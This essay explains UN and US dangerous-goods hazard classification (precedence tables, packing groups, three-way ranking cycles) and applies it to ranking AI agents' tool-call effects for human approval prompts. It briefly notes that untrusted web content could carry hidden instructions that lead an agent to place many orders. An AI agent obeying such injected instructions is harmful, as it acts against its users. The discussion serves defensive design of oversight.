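The consignor finds the saturated concentration in ppm by dividing the liquid's vapour pressure in millimetres of mercury by 760 (normal atmospheric pressure) and multiplying by a million. The board's letter gave methyl isocyanate's vapour pressure as 348 millimetres. If that figure applies at 20 °C, the saturated concentration is about 458,000 ppm, which would be enough even if the LC50 were at the 1,000 ppm limit.

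Toluene diisocyanate, a raw material for plastic foam, is nearly as poisonous, with a lethal concentration of 10 ppm over four hours. But it does not qualify, because its vapour pressure is only 0.024 mmHg. The air above a spill can therefore hold only about 32 ppm, and the test requires at least 100 ppm.

The Department of Transportation used this test in an October 1985 rule, *Packaging and Placarding Requirements for Liquids Toxic by Inhalation* (docket HM-196). The rule required a POISON label on each package in addition to its other labels, and the words "Inhalation Hazard" beside the labels on all but the smallest and largest packages. It also required POISON placards on each side and end of vehicles, and stronger packaging for many of the liquids.

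Companies and other commenters on the proposal named more than a hundred chemicals that the rule might cover, and the department found that it applied to at least 36. Eleven of the 36 had no named entry and would have travelled under generic names such as "Flammable liquid, n.o.s.". Most commenters wanted the department to mark every affected chemical in its list. The department replied that shippers were moving more than 30,000 chemicals, most of them unlisted, and would have to apply the criteria themselves.

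Two comments proposed a new hazard class for substances that are toxic by inhalation. The department refused because it did not think it needed one and planned to review the whole system under another docket, HM-181. Methyl isocyanate therefore stayed in the list as a flammable liquid, though it now required both labels. The rule improved the warnings and packaging but did not change the ranking.

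The HM-181 revision followed in 1990 and aligned American classification with the UN system. The old rule had ranked flammability above Poison B. In the present American order, liquids toxic enough by inhalation for packing group I rank fifth, while flammable liquids are in the eighth item with the other ordinary hazards. This is close to the scheme the UN committee adopted in 1978. According to the Federal Register, that scheme classed any liquid this toxic to inhale as a poison, however flammable or corrosive, unless it was radioactive or an organic peroxide.

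Methyl isocyanate is now in Division 6.1, with Class 3 as its subsidiary hazard. NOAA's *UN/NA 2480*, a data sheet for emergency crews, advises clearing 3,000 feet in every direction after a large spill without a fire, and protecting people for seven miles or more downwind. Diluting the chemical does not usually change its class. The National Transport Commission draft lists it among a few substances whose mixtures keep the same entry, unless the mixture has a hazard from the fixed order.

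The 1985 rule also revealed a problem with records. The international air rules generally banned liquids from both passenger and cargo aircraft if they were in packing group I because of the danger of inhaling them. But the UN list gave only the group, and a liquid could also be in group I because it was deadly to swallow or touch. The Department of Transportation explained that this made it unclear which liquids the ban should cover, and that the air rules had allowed some of them on cargo aircraft.

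### Frequency and the worst case

Santman may well have been right that fire killed more people in transport than poison did, but three years of records are too little to estimate how often rare disasters happen. At 16 deaths a year, ordinary accidents would take 125 years to kill as many people as one poison release that killed 2,000. If such releases happened more than once every 125 years, poison would kill more people on average than fire, even if fire had caused all 16 deaths. Nobody could tell from the records whether to expect one release in 50 years or in 500.

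The records also reflected precautions that the law did not require. Union Carbide's double-walled tank cars may be one reason no cloud of methyl isocyanate appeared in the accident figures. Using those figures to justify weaker legal requirements would have meant relying on the company to keep taking such precautions voluntarily.

There is still a case for ranking hazards by frequency, because people who handle a drum every day need to know what is most likely to go wrong. If a remote danger comes first on the label, they may be careless about the common one. This matters most when there is only one warning. Methyl isocyanate keeps a subsidiary flammable label, so moving poison to first place did not remove the fire warning.

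Ranking purely by the worst case would not work either, because one can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any substance. The UN test avoids this problem by considering only whether the air above a spill could hold a deadly concentration, which is why methyl isocyanate meets the test and toluene diisocyanate does not. Inhalation poisons are therefore ranked by the worst result that an ordinary spill could plausibly have, which is a better basis for a fixed order than either frequency or toxicity alone.

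### Which effects of a tool call should always come first

Ranking agents' hazards by past accidents would probably place destruction too high. The outage that followed the PocketOS deletion was obvious to customers, but a leak can go unnoticed for months. A count of known incidents is therefore likely to understate disclosure, just as the transport records understated poison.

Two effects have a good claim to a fixed place, in this order:

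1. **An outsider gains administrator control.** The outsider can then delete data, publish them or place orders, so the worst case includes most of the other effects.
2. **Confidential data reach the public or an unknown recipient.** Nobody can recall the data, and the people harmed may be customers who had no part in the decision, like the people downwind of a spill.

The second of these is grade I disclosure. The first is only part of grade I access change, which also includes letting strangers edit a folder. As in transport, the most dangerous part of a class gets the fixed place.

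Disclosure is therefore the primary effect of the forced push that publishes customer addresses and drops a colleague's changes, whatever grade the destruction receives. It is also the primary effect of sharing the customer folder, because the link lets strangers edit the files but doesn't make them administrators.

It seems better to leave irreversible destruction to the precedence table, although it has the strongest case of the remaining effects for always coming first. Losing the only copy of a hospital's records could easily be worse than publishing a list of addresses, and a call that did both would still have disclosure as its primary effect. But a program can often make destruction less severe by taking a backup first, or by delaying the deletion as Railway now does. There is no comparable way to make a public leak less severe. A hospital might still reasonably add destruction to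 the hazards that always come first.

The case for always ranking the other two effects first is weaker. An outside commitment usually costs money, and an approver can compare that cost with other losses. Untrusted content does its damage through later calls, so always ranking it first would put the warning on the call that reads the content instead of the calls that do the damage.

A longer list would cause two problems. If every grade I effect had a fixed place, the order of the classes would decide all the most serious conflicts, regardless of the circumstances, and the precedence table would handle only the milder ones. The top warnings would also appear more often. Claude Code's users already approve nearly all of its permission prompts, and a warning that something "always comes first" will have little effect if they see it every few minutes.

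The worst-case default makes this problem worse, because the fixed order can then rank the disclosure of a folder that is only assumed to be confidential above a certain deletion. The program should look inside the folder before ranking the effects. If it cannot, it should still rank disclosure first but tell the approver that the contents are unknown.

The record should also give the reason for the grade. "Access change, I" could mean that a stranger controls the whole system or that they can edit one folder, and only the first has a fixed place in the ranking. The air regulators had the same problem with a list that showed packing group I without the route of exposure.

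Some calls are too dangerous ever to approve, so their ranking hardly matters. The air rules ban the worst inhalation poisons, and Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending secrets to an outside party. A fixed place in the ranking is useful for calls that are occasionally legitimate, such as publishing a company's confidential sales figures on the day it announces its results.

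## Choosing between two hazards with a precedence table

Most pairs of hazards include nothing from the fixed order, so the consignor has to compare their grades. The amine in the Australian draft code, for example, is in packing group II for flammability and group I for corrosion. The consignor looks up its primary class in the precedence table. The table is in paragraph 2.0.3.3 of the Model Regulations (United Nations, 2019) and 2.1.3.10 of ADR. The American version is in section 173.2a(b) of Title 49, *Classification of a material having more than one hazard*, issued by PHMSA, the US agency for pipelines and hazardous materials.

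### How to read the table

The consignor finds one hazard and its packing group on a row and the other on a column, and reads the primary class in the cell where they meet. Each pair appears only once. In the UN version, Class 8 has columns but no rows, so a consignor with a corrosive substance looks for the other hazard in the rows.

This part of the table covers flammable liquids that are also toxic or corrosive:

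| | 6.1 I (mouth or skin) | 6.1 II | 6.1 III | 8 I | 8 II | 8 III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 I** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **3 II** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| **3 III** | 6.1 | 6.1 | 3 (6.1 for pesticides) | 8 | 8 | 3 |

For substances that are both toxic and corrosive, the answer also depends on whether they are liquid or solid and on how the poison enters the body:

| | 8 I liquid | 8 I solid | 8 II liquid | 8 II solid | 8 III |
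|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6.1 I (mouth or skin)** | 8 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| **6.1 II (inhaled)** | 8 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| **6.1 II (skin)** | 8 | 6.1 | 8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| **6.1 II (mouth)** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| **6.1 III** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Neither extract has a place for poisons in packing group I by inhalation, because the fixed order has already dealt with them.

The amine is both a flammable liquid (Class 3, packing group II) and a corrosive (Class 8, packing group I). In the precedence table, row 3 II and column 8 I meet at Class 8, so the National Transport Commission draft assigns the amine to UN 2734, "amines, liquid, corrosive, flammable, n.o.s.", in packing group I.

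In the first extract, a corrosive outranks a flammable liquid only when the corrosive's packing group is stricter. A poison can rank below a flammable liquid even when the poison's group is stricter. For example, a liquid in group II for flammability and group I for toxicity by mouth stays in Class 3. The regulations don't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the poisons left in the table mostly harm people who swallow or touch them, while a fire can reach everyone nearby.

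The versions differ slightly. The UN and American tables leave the cells for flammable liquids with oxidizing properties blank, whereas the Australian draft puts these liquids in Class 3. The draft also gives the packing group in each cell, which the others determine by a separate rule.

### The strictest packing group survives

That separate rule matters most when the table gives precedence to the less severe hazard. PHMSA uses the same pair as its example, a material that meets the criteria for both Class 3, packing group II, and Division 6.1, packing group I for oral toxicity. The table puts it in Class 3. If the packing group came from the primary hazard, the material would be in group II, but the American rule puts it in group I. FindLaw's copy, current to January 2025, has the same example.

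The United Nations states that the most stringent packing group applies "irrespective of" the precedence table. Under Canadian law, the consignor also determines the class and packing group separately. The consignor ranks the classes to find the primary one, then takes the packing group with the lowest Roman numeral from any of the hazards, and only then looks for a shipping name that fits both.

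A flammable liquid normally belongs in group I only if it boils at 35 °C or below, but this one can be in group I even if it boils at 80 °C, because its group comes from its toxicity.

The strictest packing group applies because the group helps determine how strong the packaging must be. In 1987, when the Department of Transportation proposed to adopt the UN table, it also proposed to choose the packaging for most materials by packing group and physical form instead of by hazard class. Without the rule, a liquid that kills at 5 mg/kg would have travelled in a weaker drum simply because it was also flammable. With the rule, the second hazard can be left out of the name without lowering the standard of the container.

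The United States adopted the table in the Research and Special Programs Administration's *Performance-Oriented Packaging Standards* (1990). The rule described the earlier classification procedures as "imprecise and subjective" and acknowledged that economic considerations had occasionally come before safety in classification.

### What can change the primary class

A small change in the severity of one hazard can change the classification. The solution of phenol in benzene is in group II for both toxicity and flammability, so it goes in Class 3. If the solvent had a flash point of 30 °C, its flammability would be in group III, and the solution would go in Division 6.1 even with the same toxicity.

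Whether a poison or a corrosive takes precedence can depend on whether the mixture is solid or liquid. Sodium arsenate is a poison and sodium hydroxide is a corrosive, both in group II. The National Transport Commission puts a solid mixture of the two in Division 6.1. A liquid with the same hazards and groups goes in Class 8 if it is toxic by mouth, probably because liquids splash and run, which makes a corrosive more dangerous to handle.

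The route of exposure also affects the classification. A liquid in group II for both corrosion and toxicity goes in Division 6.1 if it is toxic when inhaled, but in Class 8 if it is toxic only by mouth or through the skin.

The use of a substance can decide its class. An ordinary liquid in group III for both flammability and toxicity goes in Class 3, but a pesticide with the same measurements goes in Division 6.1. The UN, American and Canadian rules all have this exception.

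The table does not apply to some mixtures. It ranks flammable liquids above Class 9, but the Australian draft puts a group III mixture of hydrocarbons and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic oils once common in electrical equipment, in Class 9. A PCB mixture stays under the entry for PCBs if it has none of the hazards in the fixed order and no other dangerous component worse than group III. The regulators evidently preferred making an exception for PCBs to changing the general ranking.

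### The highest grade alone

A table with this many conditions takes a lot of work, and the simplest alternative is to report only the higher of the two hazards' grades. The packing group rule does this, and it works well for choosing the strength of a drum.

The highest grade alone, though, doesn't show what the danger is. A fire crew that reads only "I" cannot tell whether to worry about flames, poison or acid. Li and colleagues' five-level scale for tools has the same weakness.

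Taking the highest grade also fails to account for accumulation, since a drum with one group I hazard gets the same grade as a drum with two. The American regulator, the Research and Special Programs Administration, dealt with part of this problem separately. It proposed a minimum design pressure of 25 pounds per square inch for portable tanks carrying anything with several hazards, but after objections it kept the requirement only for liquids in packing groups I and II.

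### A weighted sum

A designer could count every hazard by giving 3 points for grade I, 2 for grade II and 1 for grade III, multiplying each by a weight for the kind of effect, and adding the results.

The trouble is that the grades are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the distance between steps. Suppose one tool call destroys the only copy of a database (grade I), and another has two grade II effects: it deletes a file that exists in last night's backup and sends a confidential document to a known supplier. With equal weights, the total depends on the points:

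| Points for I, II and III | One grade I effect | Two grade II effects |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 100, 10, 1 | 100 | 20 |

Both scales preserve the order of the grades but differ on which call is worse, and the grades alone can't settle it. Even in transport the steps between grades are uneven. For oral toxicity, the upper limit rises tenfold from group I to group II but only sixfold from group II to group III.

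The weights are another weak point. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post about a book by the consultant Douglas Hubbard, warns that both scores and weights can be highly subjective, although many official standards endorse scoring methods. If disclosure has a weight of 2 and destruction a weight of 1, someone has simply asserted that disclosure matters twice as much, however precise the numbers look.

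Adding the effects together would be sound if they had a common unit. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for fully quantitative assessment, with ranges of values and probability distributions in place of grades. That might work for an agent that only places orders, because its mistakes cost money. A leaked diagnosis is much harder to price, and a made-up price would bring back the problem of subjective weights.

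### One strict order of classes

A strict order of hazards is the easiest method to learn. If flammable always outranked toxic, and toxic always outranked corrosive, a consignor could memorize the ranking and choose a class without the packing groups.

But no strict order can reproduce the table. Flammability is primary in 13 of the 18 cells in the first extract above, so a rule that always put it first would give the wrong class in the other five. For substances that are both toxic and corrosive, toxicity is primary in 13 cells of the second extract and corrosion in 12, so either order would be wrong for about half of them. These figures count cells, not shipments, and some combinations may be very rare.

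A strict order ignores severity. The old American rule that kept methyl isocyanate classed as a flammable liquid had this fault. A strict order is defensible only where severity would hardly change the answer, and those are roughly the cases the fixed order is meant for.

### Does the criticism of risk matrices apply to the table?

The precedence table looks like a risk matrix, a grid that many organisations use to rank dangers. Likelihood runs along one side of the matrix and severity along the other, and each cell gives a priority such as "high" or "low". Cox (2008) pointed out in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that standards had helped to spread these grids, but little research had tested whether they improved decisions.

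A matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a likelihood counts as high from 50% and a loss from £50,000. A 50% chance of losing £10,000 then has a high likelihood and a low loss, so it gets a medium priority. A 45% chance of losing £45,000 is low on both and gets a low priority, although its average loss is about £20,000, compared with £5,000 for the first risk. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns of such reversals and adds that grades can hide a risk many times larger than the rest.

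The precedence table has three weaknesses. A liquid in packing group II for oral toxicity goes in Class 3 if its flash point is 22 °C and in Division 6.1 if it is 24 °C, although the two liquids are almost equally flammable. Packing group I also has no upper limit, so a poison that kills at 5 mg/kg gets the same grade as one that kills at a thousandth of that dose. The regulations don't include reasons for the individual cells, so an outsider can't check whether the committee chose well.

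A company may use a risk matrix to decide which dangers to spend money on, and a danger in the wrong cell may get none. But the precedence table only determines which of two hazards comes first on the same drum. If the flash point falls just on the wrong side of 23 °C, the label still shows the other hazard and the strictest packing group still applies. The table also needs no arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the distance between grades. The committee can fill each cell by comparing the two hazards directly.

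Defenders of qualitative ranking argue that people are more likely to use it in a crisis because it is simple and needs little data. The *Cautionary Note* rejects this argument in the case of national security threats, where analysts have time to estimate the numbers. Its objection applies less to an approver who has a few seconds to judge a tool call, or to a program that must give the same answer every time.

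### Choosing the kind and the severity separately

The lesson for agents is to choose the primary effect and the overall grade in separate steps. The primary effect determines what the approver should check and which safeguards apply. The overall grade should be the highest grade of any effect, primary or not, and it determines how strict the approval should be, for example whether a person has to see the request.

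Take a tool that reads a public web page into the agent's working text and saves a copy over an existing file. Anyone could have written the page, so the call has grade I for intake of untrusted content. The grade for destruction depends on the file. These rankings are illustrative:

| The overwritten file | Destruction | Untrusted content | Primary effect | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user can restore it at once | III | I | Untrusted content | I |
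| It exists only in last night's backup | II | I | Destruction | I |
| No other copy exists | I | I | Destruction | I |

The order changes between the top two rows, just as it does for a liquid in group I for toxicity by mouth when its flammability moves from group III to group II. With grade II destruction, the loss ranks first because it happens as soon as the call runs, while the web page can do harm only through a later call. The approver can ask for a fresh backup before agreeing. But the page is still dangerous, so the call should still get the scrutiny of a grade I action.

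Agents should not copy the transport practice of pairing one hazard with a packing group that came from another. In transport the pairing matters little, because the packing group is used mainly to select a container. But an approver who reads "destruction, I" will assume that nobody can restore the file, which is false in the middle row. The label should instead read "destruction, II; overall I because of untrusted content".

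A full table would take some effort to agree on. Five effect classes make ten pairs, and with three grades for each class, that is 90 cells. The fixed place for grade I disclosure settles 12 of them. A sixth class, such as physical harm, would add another 45. A program can look up any cell instantly, but people would have to fill in the table, and they would probably disagree about close cases, such as whether an irreversible deletion outranks an order that the user cannot cancel.

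## Ranking three or more hazards

The precedence table compares hazards in pairs, but a liquid can be flammable, toxic and corrosive at once. The consignor then compares two of the hazards, and compares whichever takes precedence with the third. The order usually doesn't matter, but for some liquids the same drum can end up in any of three classes, depending on which two hazards are compared first.

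### Comparing the winner with the next hazard

ADR explains the method through a worked example, which the National Transport Commission draft reproduces. A liquid mixture is in packing group III for flammability (Class 3), group II for toxicity (Division 6.1) and group I for corrosion (Class 8). In the table, the entry where row 3 III meets column 6.1 II is Division 6.1, so toxicity takes precedence over flammability. Toxicity is then compared with corrosion, and the entry for liquids where row 6.1 II meets column 8 I is Class 8. The mixture therefore travels in packing group I as UN 2922, "corrosive liquid, toxic, n.o.s.", a name that leaves out the flammability.

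Any other starting pair also leads to Class 8. Group I corrosion outranks each of the other two hazards in a direct comparison, and a hazard that outranks all the others ranks first regardless of the order in which they are compared.

The example doesn't settle whether a packing group raised in one comparison carries over to the next. Suppose a liquid is in group II for flammability and in group I for both corrosion and toxicity by mouth. In the Australian draft, the cell for the flammable and toxic pair is "3, I", because the toxicity raises the packing group. A consignor who uses that raised group in the next comparison will put the liquid in Class 3, because 3 I outranks 8 I, while one who keeps flammability at group II will choose Class 8, because 8 I outranks 3 II. Keeping flammability at group II seems better, since a poison doesn't make a liquid easier to ignite. The question doesn't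 arise with the American table, which gives only the class in each cell.

### Liquids with no overall winner

Some combinations have no hazard that outranks both of the others. Take a liquid that gives off flammable gas in water (4.3), poisons people through the skin (6.1) and is corrosive (8), all in packing group I. The regulations do not discuss this case, but the result follows from three cells of the table:

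| Compared first | Winner | Compared next with | Final class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 and 6.1 | 6.1 | 8 | 8 |
| 6.1 and 8 | 8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 4.3 and 8 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

Toxicity outranks the reaction with water, corrosion outranks toxicity, and the reaction with water outranks corrosion. Because the ranking is circular, whichever hazard the consignor compares last takes precedence. A solid with the same three grades avoids this problem because group I toxicity in solids outranks both corrosion and the reaction with water, so the solid goes in Division 6.1.

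The American table, in eCFR's *Shippers—General Requirements for Shipments and Packagings*, current to July 2026, gives precedence to the same hazard in all three cells. UNECE's *Agreement Concerning the International Carriage of Dangerous Goods by Road (ADR)* (2025), a list of corrections to the current road rules, changes only the name of one substance in the notes to the European table. The rail amendments for 2027, in OTIF's *Modification of the Annex, as amended, to the Regulation concerning the International* (2026), do not change the table.

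The hazards need not all be severe. A liquid in group II for flammability, group III for its reaction with water and group II for corrosion also has no overall winner. Here the final class depends on how the consignor treats the packing group as well:

| Compared first | Final class if the winner takes the stricter group | Final class if each hazard keeps its own group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 II and 4.3 III | 4.3 | 8 |
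| 3 II and 8 II | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 4.3 III and 8 II | 3 | 3 |

A consignor who carries the stricter group forward, as the cells in the Australian draft suggest, gets two answers instead of three, because doing so treats a mild reaction with water as a moderate one.

The most ordinary case is probably a liquid pesticide in group III for flammability, toxicity and corrosion. Its toxicity outranks its flammability because of the exception for pesticides, flammability outranks corrosion, and corrosion outranks toxicity. Without the exception, flammability would outrank both of the others and the liquid would go in Class 3. The exception therefore creates a cycle, though it looks harmless when the consignor is comparing only two hazards.

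That pesticide is the only liquid with these three hazards in which no hazard takes precedence over both of the others, provided each hazard keeps its own packing group. Cycles are more common among water-reactive liquids. The table distinguishes 36 combinations of grades for liquids that are flammable, water-reactive and toxic, and 10 of them form a cycle. For liquids that are flammable, water-reactive and corrosive, 4 of the 27 combinations do. Many of these combinations may be rare in practice or chemically impossible, so the counts are a poor guide to how many real shipments are affected.

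A cycle causes fewer problems in transport than it otherwise would, because the strictest packing group applies whichever class takes precedence. The water-reactive poison would still need group I packaging. But its shipping name and other conditions of carriage would depend on the order in which the hazards were compared, which could be arbitrary or chosen by the consignor. A consignor who preferred the terms for one class could compare that hazard last and still claim to have followed the official method.

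### Condorcet's paradox

The French mathematician Condorcet described the same pattern in voting in 1785. Suppose three friends are choosing a restaurant. One ranks Italian food first, Thai second and Indian third. Another ranks Thai first, Indian second and Italian third, and the last ranks Indian first, Italian second and Thai third. Two of the three prefer Italian to Thai, two prefer Thai to Indian, and two prefer Indian to Italian, so the group has no consistent ranking even though each friend does. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the option left out of the first vote wins.

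Different considerations can create a cycle in the precedence table, much as different voters can in an election. How fast a hazard acts might decide one cell, and how far it reaches might decide another. A committee can have a good reason for every cell and still produce a cycle, because filling in one pair at a time doesn't ensure that the rankings are consistent.

Neither a strict order of classes nor a weighted sum can produce a cycle. If flammability scores higher than toxicity, and toxicity higher than corrosion, then flammability must score higher than corrosion. This is an advantage of both methods, although they have other faults. The precedence table can account for circumstances that a single scale would ignore, but it occasionally produces cycles as a result.

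### The American paper of 2000

In April 2000 the United States asked the UN sub-committee on dangerous goods to deal with substances that have more than two hazards. Its paper, *Precedence of Hazard Characteristics* (United Nations, 2000), pointed out that the Model Regulations had no guidance on choosing the primary hazard of such substances. The n.o.s. entries covered two hazards at most. When consignors added subsidiary labels to warn of every danger, carriers often refused the packages because the regulations did not specifically provide for the additional labels.

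The paper did not mention cycles. It called for a clear procedure and suggested that the regulations could at least require the consignor to satisfy the competent authority, the government body that approves classifications.

It also reported that the table for pairs had no entry for a flammable liquid that reacts with water, although international shipments of such substances were increasing. Examples included organometallic compounds, in which carbon is bonded to a metal, dissolved in flammable solvents. The American expert suggested putting flammability first unless the reaction with water was in a stricter packing group. A liquid in group II for flammability, for example, would have gone in Division 4.3 only if its reaction with water was in group I. The present table instead puts the reaction with water first in all nine combinations of packing groups, possibly because fire crews so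 often use water.

The UN committee probably settled this pair in its twelfth revised edition, judging by the American version. In October 2002 the cells for the pair were still blank in the rule that PHMSA now issues, and by 2011 they contained Division 4.3. The 2011 text lists only one amendment to the section between those dates, on 31 July 2003. On that day the Research and Special Programs Administration's *Harmonization With the United Nations Recommendations, International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code* (2003) brought American law into line with the UN's twelfth revised edition.

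The American suggestion would have prevented 13 of the 14 cycles counted above for flammable, water-reactive liquids that are also toxic or corrosive. The remaining cycle would have involved a liquid in group II for flammability and group I for both its reaction with water and its toxicity through the skin. The adopted version is simpler and gives more weight to the danger of reaction with water, but it leaves far more three-way conflicts unresolved.

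The request for a procedure seems to have achieved less. The current American rule in the eCFR still has no method for ranking a third hazard beyond the table itself. Canada's regulations require the consignor to rank all of a substance's classes to find the primary one, which is impossible for the water-reactive poison because Canada's table contains the same cycle. The table also still has no entry for flammable liquids that react with water. A consignor in Canada may instead use a classification from the UN, sea or air rules. This helps with the missing pair but not with the cycle, because the cycle came from the international table.

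### Ways out of a cycle

The simplest remedy is a backup order that applies only when the table produces a cycle. Regulators could, for example, put the reaction with water first, then toxicity, then corrosion. Every consignor would get the same answer, and the table would still decide all the other cases. However, a backup order ignores severity, so someone would have to defend a ranking that sometimes looks wrong.

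Consignors would also get a consistent answer if they had to compare hazards in order of class number, as ADR's example happens to do. But when the hazards form a cycle, the one compared last takes precedence. That would always be the one with the highest class number, although the numbers don't rank the classes by danger.

Regulators could use severity to break the cycle, by comparing only the hazards in the substance's strictest packing group. For the liquid with 3 II, 4.3 III and 8 II, they would ignore the mild reaction with water and assign Class 3. This method does not help with the pesticide or the water-reactive poison, whose hazards are all in the same group. It also overrides the committee's decision that even a mild reaction with water outranks flammability.

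If a substance has its own named entry, the consignor doesn't have to compare its hazards. Trichlorosilane, a liquid used to make silicon for computer chips, has the entry UN 1295, in Division 4.3 with Classes 3 and 8 as subsidiary hazards. An ICAO working paper for the air rules (2025) lists ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilize equipment, as toxic (2.3) with flammable (2.1) and corrosive (8) as subsidiary hazards. Experts can weigh the evidence for each substance, and consignors then only have to look up the classification. But somebody has to propose each entry, and the UN committee revises the list only every two years, so named entries suit chemicals that many companies ship but not a mixture that one factory has just developed.

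The consignor can ask the competent authority about the new mixture. According to a note in J. J. Keller's copy of the Canadian rules, a classifier may contact Transport Canada when a substance meets the criteria for more than one of the top-ranked classes. A cycle could be settled the same way. Referral allows for judgement, but the shipment has to wait and authorities in two countries may give different answers, so it makes sense only if cycles are rare.

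### A tool call with three effects

Suppose an agent uses one call to renew a software service through an online marketplace. The call places an order that the user can cancel for a fee, so it is grade II for outside commitment. It overwrites the service's saved settings, whose only other copy is in last night's backup, so it is grade II for destruction. It returns the seller's page, including reviews that anyone could have written, so it is grade I for intake of untrusted content. None of these effects has a fixed place in the ranking.

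The designers of the agent might fill in the three pairs like this:

| Pair | Ranked first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction II and untrusted content I | Destruction | The loss is immediate |
| Outside commitment II and destruction II | Outside commitment | The backup can restore the settings, but cancelling always costs money |
| Untrusted content I and outside commitment II | Untrusted content | The fee is limited, while hidden instructions could lead to many more orders |

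Each decision is reasonable, but together they form a cycle. A program that compares destruction with commitment, then compares the higher-ranked hazard with untrusted content, will put untrusted content first. A program that starts by comparing commitment with untrusted content will put destruction first. Two approvers could see different warnings for the same call, even though both programs use the same table.

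Referring cycles to an official works poorly for AI agents. A drum can wait in a warehouse for a reply, but if a common combination of effects forms a cycle, somebody will have to settle it every time it occurs, while the agent waits. It is better to find the cycles before the agent runs.

Checking for cycles is much easier for tool calls than for chemicals, because the table is small and a program can test all of it. Five effect classes with three grades each give 270 combinations of three effects, and the fixed order already settles some of them. The program doesn't need to test calls with four or five effects, because if every pair has a winner and no three effects form a cycle, any larger set also has a consistent ranking.

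Here the designers should reverse the last of the three decisions. The first puts immediate harm ahead of harm that depends on a later call, and the same principle would put the order ahead of the web page. The ranking is then outside commitment first, then destruction, then untrusted content, in whatever sequence the program compares them. The change also affects calls that have only an outside commitment and untrusted content, so the designers need to check that they agree with the new result for those calls. If they don't, they can keep the original decision for that pair and write a named entry for the combination of three.

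Each effect should keep its own grade throughout the comparison. If destruction took on untrusted content's grade I after ranking above it, the program would treat the overwritten settings as an irreversible loss when comparing them with the order, although a backup exists. The overall grade is still I, so the label would read "outside commitment, II; overall I because of untrusted content". The label omits the overwritten settings, much as "corrosive liquid, toxic, n.o.s." omits the flammability of ADR's mixture.

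## Showing the hazards that did not come first

The shipping name of ADR's mixture omits its flammability, but a label on the drum can still warn of it. Transport law keeps the lower-ranked hazards visible on the package and in the paperwork, but allows fewer of them to be shown on the vehicle. An approval prompt has even less room than a drum, so its designers also have to decide which effects to leave out.

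### Labels and shipping papers

A dangerous goods label is a diamond with a symbol and a class number. A package has one for its primary hazard and usually another for each subsidiary hazard. If a substance is listed by name, its entry gives the labels it needs. For other substances, a table in eCFR's *Labeling*, the American rule as it stood in August 2026, shows which subsidiary hazards need a label. Nearly all do, even in packing group III. The exception is a group III flammable liquid with a flash point of 38 °C or higher, which can travel by road or rail without the extra label.

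The ADR mixture is in packing group III for flammability. If the mixture's flash point were 30 °C, a drum of it would need three labels under American rules. At 45 °C, the drum would need three labels on a ship but only two on a truck.

The consignor must put the labels within 150 mm of each other, and each one shows its class number in the lower corner. The labels don't show which hazard is primary, so a loader who needs the ranking has to check the shipping name or the papers.

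Some subsidiary labels are unnecessary:

- A corrosive doesn't need a poison label if it is toxic only because it destroys tissue.
- A package with a "spontaneously combustible" label doesn't need a "flammable solid" label as well.
- One label with the word OXYGEN can replace the two that a cylinder of oxygen would otherwise need.
- An explosive needs a poison label only if its toxicity is in packing group I or II.

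The exception for explosives omits the label for a mild hazard when a much worse one is present. The other exceptions remove labels that would add little. The American rule also bans labels for hazards that the contents don't have, so a consignor can't add extra ones as a precaution.

The shipping paper does show the ranking. eCFR's *Description of hazardous material on shipping papers* requires the UN number, name, class and packing group in that order, with subsidiary classes in brackets after the primary one. Its example is "UN2744, Cyclobutyl chloroformate, 6.1, (8, 3), PG II", a liquid that is primarily toxic but also corrosive and flammable. The entry gives only one packing group, so the reader can't tell from it which of the three hazards reaches group II.

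European papers use the same brackets. *Consignment procedures*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), notes that papers on an international journey may not be in English, which is one reason for the fixed layout. An inspector who can't read the words can still find the class and the brackets.

### What a vehicle may leave out

Large diamonds called placards go on the sides and ends of vehicles and tanks. In the United States they show the primary hazard, and eCFR's *Placarding* makes most subsidiary placards optional. A placard for a subsidiary hazard is compulsory in these cases:

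- the substance is poisonous by inhalation;
- it is dangerous when wet;
- the load includes 454 kg or more of uranium hexafluoride, which needs corrosive and poison placards as well as any radioactive one.

A road vehicle carrying less than 454 kg of packaged flammable liquids or corrosives normally needs no placards. This exemption does not apply to a liquid that is also dangerous when wet.

The rule doesn't explain why it singles out inhalation poisons and water-reactive substances. The likely reason is that a fire crew could make a fatal mistake in the first few minutes by spraying water on the cargo or standing downwind without breathing apparatus. Few other subsidiary hazards would change the crew's first steps so much.

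As a result, an American tank car of methyl isocyanate must have a POISON INHALATION HAZARD placard, but the FLAMMABLE placard is optional. Before the reforms that followed Bhopal, the chemical travelled with the fire warning but not the poison warning.

European lorries that carry packages show even less. According to HSE, they have a plain orange plate at the front and back, with hazard diamonds only for explosives and radioactive material, the top two items in ADR's fixed order. HSE's *Is it an offence to display hazard diamonds on vans?* tells inspectors to advise other carriers to remove full-sized placards from their vans. Tanks and freight containers do carry diamonds. According to the *Checklist for Marking and Placarding of Cargo Transport Units* (2025), a container also needs subsidiary placards, unless the primary placard for other goods inside already covers the hazard.

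People therefore see more detail the closer they are to the goods. A driver in the next lane sees a plain plate, a loader sees every diamond on the drum, and someone with the papers can read the ranking.

### Symbols that drop out by rule

Chemicals in workplaces and shops have a different label, based on the UN's Globally Harmonized System (GHS). The European Union applies it through EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008* (2008), whose current consolidated text dates from May 2026. The label can show several symbols, and Article 26 reduces their number. reachonline.eu's *Principles of precedence for hazard pictograms* gives most of the rules, and *Commission Regulation (EU) No 286/2011* (2011) added the one for gas cylinders:

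| If the label needs | Then |
|---|---|
| An exploding bomb | The flame and the oxidizer symbol are usually optional |
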